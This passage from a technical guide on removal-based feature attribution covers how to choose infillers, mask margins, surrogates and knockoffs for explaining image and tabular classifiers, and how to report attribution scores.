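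## Choosing and reporting an infilling procedure

### Whether to use a generator

Whether an explanation by removal needs a generator depends mainly on how much the method removes at once. In the text experiments, BERT's infills didn't clearly help when a method removed one word at a time, but they did help LIME, which hides about half the words. If the method removes one small feature, it makes sense to start with a few simple fills, such as grey, blur and a patch from another photograph. If the scores agree, a generator would add computation and a second source of error for little gain. If they disagree, or if the method hides many regions together, a good generator is probably worth using.

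Using an older generator can be worse than using none. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) ran LIME on photographs, filling each hidden segment with its mean colour, with the inpainter DeepFill, or with the newer inpainter LaMa. They measured how far the filled pictures were from real ones (FID) and how well the classifier recognised a tight crop around the highlighted area (the saliency metric). Lower scores are better on both.

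| Fill | FID | Saliency metric, mean | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 30.5 | −1.625 | 4.4 |
| DeepFill | 56.5 | −1.637 | 8.7 |
| LaMa | 6.7 | −1.766 | 12.1 |

Lindl and colleagues found that images filled by DeepFill were further from real photographs than images filled with flat colour, though they used a reimplementation of DeepFill that may not match the original. Images filled by LaMa were much closer. LaMa's advantage on the saliency metric is modest relative to the variation between images, since scores for the middle half of the 100 test images spanned more than a point with every fill. In one photograph of a band-aid, LIME missed the band-aid with all eight simple fills tested and found it with LaMa, but one example doesn't show how often that happens.

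Larger generators are much slower. *Aligned Stable Inpainting* reports that an inpainter built on FLUX takes about 2.9 seconds per image. At that speed, generating the 1,000 altered images that LIME typically needs would take about 48 minutes.

Fixed fills are risky for tables too, because the meaning of zero depends on how a column is coded. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model with a gender column. When men are coded as 0, filling with zeros gives "male" a score of 0. When they are coded as 1, "male" gets a score of −10 for the same prediction. Filling with the column's average removes this discrepancy.

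*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes a remedy that doesn't use a generator. It keeps the black pixels or placeholder words, freezes the classifier, and trains a linear layer on its outputs to correct the bias that the placeholders cause. This takes little compute, and there is no generator that could redraw the removed object. But the layer receives only the classifier's outputs, so it applies the same correction to two masked inputs with identical outputs, even if the placeholder distorted the output for only one of them.

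### Drawing the mask

A single mask should hide all the things that predict one another, because masking them separately lets redundancy lower the score of each. Wen and colleagues merged objects with the same label when they were less than 30 pixels apart, so candles arranged in a heart counted as one object. However, very large masks leave little context to guide the infiller. Their 30% limit is a reasonable starting point for single objects.

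The mask also needs a margin around the object. In an example from Lindl and colleagues, the mask missed the edges of three rose hips, and LaMa rebuilt all three from what was left. With a wider mask, LaMa painted background instead. They tried margins of 0, 3, 5 and 8 pixels. LaMa's mean saliency score was best with 3 pixels (−1.816) and worst with 8 (−1.692), whereas DeepFill's was best with 8 (−1.744). With 100 images, differences this small don't establish a best margin.

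Margins also make the explanation less precise. A 3-pixel margin makes a 50-pixel square 25% larger, and an 8-pixel margin makes it 74% larger. When neighbouring segments both have margins, the pixels along their border belong to both masks. Lindl and colleagues suspect that this overlap is one reason repeated runs agreed with each other slightly less when using LaMa than when using mean colour (0.852 against 0.889, where 1 means identical rankings). The practical course is to widen the mask until no edges of the object show in a sample of infills, then use that margin for every region.

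Widening the mask by a few pixels won't cover a shadow or reflection, and *OSOR* notes that general inpainters are sensitive to the mask when such effects extend beyond it. It is defensible either to mask the shadow, which gives a score for the boat and its shadow together, or to leave it visible, which gives a score for the boat alone. The second score will be lower because the shadow carries some of the same information as the boat. The report should state which score the heatmap shows.

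Some image editors alter an object's shadow or the light it casts without being asked. When Wen and colleagues used Nano Banana 2 to remove a television, its pink light also disappeared from the wall. This changes the visible part $x_V$, so the score includes the effect of the light. The researchers checked for such changes by comparing the pixels outside a widened mask before and after editing, and found that they were only weakly related to the size of the removed object (a correlation of −0.166). Pasting the original pixels back outside the mask removes the problem, though it can leave a seam.

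Deletion is the safer default with an inpainter, because preservation lets the inpainter copy the kept object into the surroundings. To test whether the object alone is enough, one can generate the background separately. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues did this by creating 15 kinds of scene on blank canvases and pasting the seals from 44 photographs into each. The inpainter never had the seal as input, so it couldn't copy it. The detector missed the seals in only 42 of the 660 pictures, although it missed them 32% of the time on beaches. It also mistook parts of some backgrounds, including clouds, for seals, so a detection counts as evidence only if it lies on the pasted animal. Many of the scenes, such as offices, were also nothing like the seals' real surroundings, so the experiment is a stress test and doesn't estimate an attribution score.

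### Choosing the infiller

An infiller trained on the classifier's own data produces content similar to what the classifier was trained on but may share its biases, while one trained on other data may be unable to generate the relevant objects. LaMa's developers trained it on scenes and celebrity faces, but Lindl and colleagues used it to explain a classifier with 1,000 object classes. LaMa may therefore paint many of those objects less often than they occur in real photographs, which would make those objects' attribution scores too high. Photographs from the place where the classifier will be used are the best training data if there are enough of them. If there are only a few hundred, they are more useful for checking held-out residuals.

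An infiller used for attribution scores should normally have no prompt, or the same neutral prompt for every image. A prompt for a particular object suits a different question, such as whether the detector mistakes boats for seals, and the infiller may not follow it. When Aghakishiyeva and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to replace seals with boats, only 20 of the 44 results contained a plausible boat, and the detector still reported a seal in ten of those 20. It found no seal in 26 of the 44 pictures, but only ten of those 26 contained a plausible boat. Anyone using a prompt should sort the infills by what they contain before counting detections.

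They also fixed the random seed at 42 for every experiment. This lets others reproduce the pictures but doesn't show how much the result depends on the seed. It is better to publish a list of seeds and average the results over them. LaMa can't be averaged this way because it returns only one completion for each masked image. An infiller that samples is therefore preferable whenever the content of the gap is uncertain. If sampling is too slow for a whole heatmap, the user can make the heatmap with a fast inpainter and then sample many infills for the few regions that matter to the conclusion.

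### Using object-removal tools

Developers of object-removal tools have found several ways to reduce unwanted objects. In *Aligned Stable Inpainting*, changing the base model from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX-Fill had the largest effect, lowering the count of unwanted objects from 274 to 27. The paper's first correction lowered the count to 87 for Stable Diffusion, but only to 23 for FLUX-Fill. A redesigned version lowered the FLUX-Fill count to 5.

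Yuan and colleagues trained an inpainter with several masks per object and tested it on 300 scenes for which they had a version without the object. Its outputs had an average LPIPS distance of 0.084 from that version, compared with 0.104 for the ordinary Stable Diffusion XL inpainter. Training with only wider masks gave 0.087 and with only reshaped masks 0.086, so each contributed. LPIPS measures how similar the output is to the empty scene and doesn't count objects in the filled region.

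Two other tools, *SmartEraser* (2025) and *OmniEraser* (2025), keep the removed object in the generator's input to identify what to erase. *EraseLoRA* (2025) describes methods that weaken the connections among masked pixels inside the network and direct the network towards the visible pixels.

These tools are suitable for finding out what the classifier would do if the object were absent, but not for computing the attribution score, because real photographs sometimes do have an object in the gap. In the boat example, an eraser that never paints a boat gives 0.80 instead of the correct 0.575. A tool that receives the removed object also doesn't sample from $G(\cdot \mid x_V)$, because two photographs with the same visible water can get different infills depending on what the mask hid.

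*Aligned Stable Inpainting* reports FID scores that give some evidence of this departure. FLUX-Fill scored 12.2, while OmniPaint and OmniEraser, two removal tools built on FLUX, scored 14.0 and 31.8. The removal tools therefore matched real photographs less well, although the test used general masks that may have been unfamiliar to them.

A correction can still be useful if the user adjusts its strength. *Aligned Stable Inpainting* shows that increasing $\lambda$ never increases the infills' average squared distance from the blurry prediction, so a stronger correction tends to suppress anything unusual. With a perfect infiller, a correction with $\lambda D^2 = 5$ raises the boat's score from the correct 0.575 to 0.76. If the infiller instead paints a boat 80% of the time and the blurry prediction reflects the true 30%, the same correction reduces the 80% to 35% and gives a score of 0.54,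 which is nearly right. The strength should be set so that infills contain as many objects as held-out photographs do, whereas a photo editor would aim for none.

### Surrogates and knockoffs

A surrogate avoids infills by predicting the classifier's average output from the visible features. Olsen and Christensen describe how to train one. With three features, each row of data becomes six training examples, one for every way of showing some features but not all. The hidden values become zero, extra columns mark which features are visible, and the target is always the classifier's output on the complete row. Training minimises the squared error, which for a surrogate $g$ is

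$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x_V))^2 \mid x_V\big] = \mathrm{Var}_p(f) + \big(m_p - g(x_V)\big)^2,$$

where $m_p$ is again the average output over real completions. The surrogate can't change the first term, so the best it can do is output $m_p$. For the boat photograph, it would return 0.325 without painting anything.

Training a separate model for each set of visible features would require 254 models for eight features. A single surrogate for all the sets is more practical, and *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* lists many regression models that could be used, from elastic nets to neural networks. A surrogate is often the best choice for tabular data because it needs no realistic samples and gives an answer in one step.

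A surrogate has two drawbacks. Each classifier needs its own surrogate, whereas a single infiller can serve many classifiers. A surrogate also produces no infilled images to inspect. If it learned from the sailing club's archive, where 80% of the gaps hold a boat, it would return 0.70, and there would be no image in which to see why. Held-out residuals also work for surrogates, so they are the main safeguard.

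Knockoffs are made as unlike the original values as possible, but swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged. If two columns are always equal, a knockoff of the second must also equal the first, because otherwise the swap would change the joint distribution. The knockoff is then identical to the original, so the score is zero. Knockoffs therefore can't show whether a classifier uses a feature that its neighbours fully determine.

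Knockoffs are also hard to make for images. Popescu and colleagues generated them one pixel at a time, with one pass through a variational autoencoder per pixel, which takes 784 passes for a small handwritten digit and about 50,000 for a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. The quality depended on the autoencoder. One with 16 internal variables overfitted, and one with 5 worked better. Popescu and colleagues tested only digits, so there is little reason yet to prefer knockoffs for photographs.

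### Generators tied to the classifier

Some researchers object that a general infiller is trained without the classifier. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), in *GANMEX*, argue that a heatmap made with a pretrained inpainter, as in Chang's method, reflects the inpainter more than the classifier. Their own method explains why a classifier chose one class over another, such as 0 over 6. It redraws the whole image as the nearest realistic 6, rather than filling a hole, and uses the new image as the reference for a heatmap.

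They use a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns by trying to fool a second network that separates real images from generated ones. Normally a further network judges the class of the generated image. Shih and colleagues replaced it with the classifier being explained. For an original $x$ and a redrawn image $\tilde x$, the generator minimises

$$L_{\text{real}} - \lambda_1 \log f_c(\tilde x) + \lambda_2 \lVert \tilde x - x \rVert_1 + L_{\text{back}}.$$

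The first term penalises unrealistic images. The second rewards a high probability $f_c$ for the other class, and the third keeps the image close to the original. The last penalises failure to recover the original when translating back, and mainly helps to stabilise training.

To test whether the classifier's involvement mattered, they trained a similar GAN with its own class judge. Its redrawn digits looked much like those from GANMEX. But when they randomised the classifier layer by layer, the plain GAN's digits and heatmaps changed little, while GANMEX's changed much more. They concluded that the plain GAN's explanations were not specific to the classifier.

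That conclusion is fair for their heatmaps but applies only partly to infilling. A GAN trained without the classifier will draw the same digits whatever happens to the classifier. A correct infiller would too, because the true conditional distribution doesn't depend on the classifier. The heatmaps probably stayed similar in part because methods such as Integrated Gradients multiply each gradient by the difference between the original pixel and the reference pixel, which traces the altered strokes even if the gradients are random. The attribution score isn't multiplied by this difference.

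Tying the generator to the classifier can also cause the opposite fault to restoration, because the term with $f_c$ rewards infills that change the classifier's output. Suppose a boat classifier gives 0.90 for 99% of the real completions of a patch of sky. The other 1% contain a cloud texture that lowers the output to 0.05 because of a flaw in the network. The correct score for the sky is about 0.01. An infiller guided to lower the boat probability, $f$, might weight the real completions by $(1 - f)^2$. It would then produce the rare texture 48% of the time, and the score would rise to 0.41. The heatmap would show the sky as important even though every infill is realistic. A randomisation check wouldn't detect this, because the infills change whenever the classifier does.

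Guided images are better used as examples of what would change the classifier's answer, ideally after testing them on a second classifier. They require training a generator for each classifier, and Shih and colleagues found that quality depended on the number of classes, the images per class and the image size. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) uses generated healthy versions of medical scans as references and compares one with an average over 50, though averaging wouldn't remove a bias that all 50 share.

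### Reporting the infills and the range

Each heatmap should appear beside several randomly chosen infills of its most important regions, with the classifier's output under each infill, so that readers can check for restored and invented objects themselves. The report should also give the infiller and its version, its training data if known, the prompt, the seeds, the number of infills and the mask margin.

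Users should also report how many infills they discarded. If they discarded every infill containing a boat, as Wen and colleagues discarded failed removals, the score would rise from 0.575 to 0.80 even with a perfect infiller.

Wen and colleagues repeated all 1,306 removals with MAT, an inpainter of a different design, and reran their main comparisons. Their conclusions held even though MAT sometimes left visible traces. An attribution study can follow this example by filling each region with more than one infiller and reporting the lowest and highest scores.

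Suppose one region scores between 0.20 and 0.88 depending on the infiller, and another between 0.40 and 0.47. Neither range includes zero, so the classifier responds to something in both regions, provided the infills left no seam and changed nothing outside the mask. The first range is too wide to show whether that region matters more or less than the second, and at least one infiller's score for it must be wrong by 0.34 or more.

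A reader can conclude that replacing the second region with content from any of these infillers lowers the probability by 0.40 to 0.47 on average, and can reasonably rank it above a region that scores between 0.05 and 0.12. The correct score may still lie outside 0.40 to 0.47 if the infillers share a bias. The infillers may also agree by chance if each score averages too few infills. With only ten infills each, two runs of the same perfect infiller on the boat photograph would differ by more than 0.07 about 81% of the time.

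### When to withhold a score

Before making the heatmap, the user should set a tolerance, which is the largest error that wouldn't change anyone's decision. For probabilities, 0.10 is a sensible starting point, though the choice is a judgement. A region should get a numerical score only if:

1. at least two infillers with different training data have scored it, with enough infills to make chance differences small;
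2. their scores differ by no more than the tolerance;
3. each infiller's mean held-out residual is within the tolerance, on similar scenes and masks from the place where the classifier will run.

The user can drop an infiller that fails the third condition, but should do so before seeing the heatmap and should name the dropped infiller in the report. If fewer than two infillers remain, the heatmap should show the region hatched and without a number, because leaving it pale would suggest that it is unimportant.

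A low score that passes means only that the region adds little information beyond what its surroundings provide. Claiming that the classifier ignores the region also requires testing the classifier with the region filled with many kinds of content.

In the boat example, this rule rejects the infiller that paints a boat 80% of the time, the one that always paints open water, and the one that paints a dock, because each has a mean held-out residual above 0.10 in absolute value. The boat therefore gets no score. The report can still give the classifier's output for each kind of infill: 0.85 with a boat, 0.10 with open water, and 0.02 with a dock.
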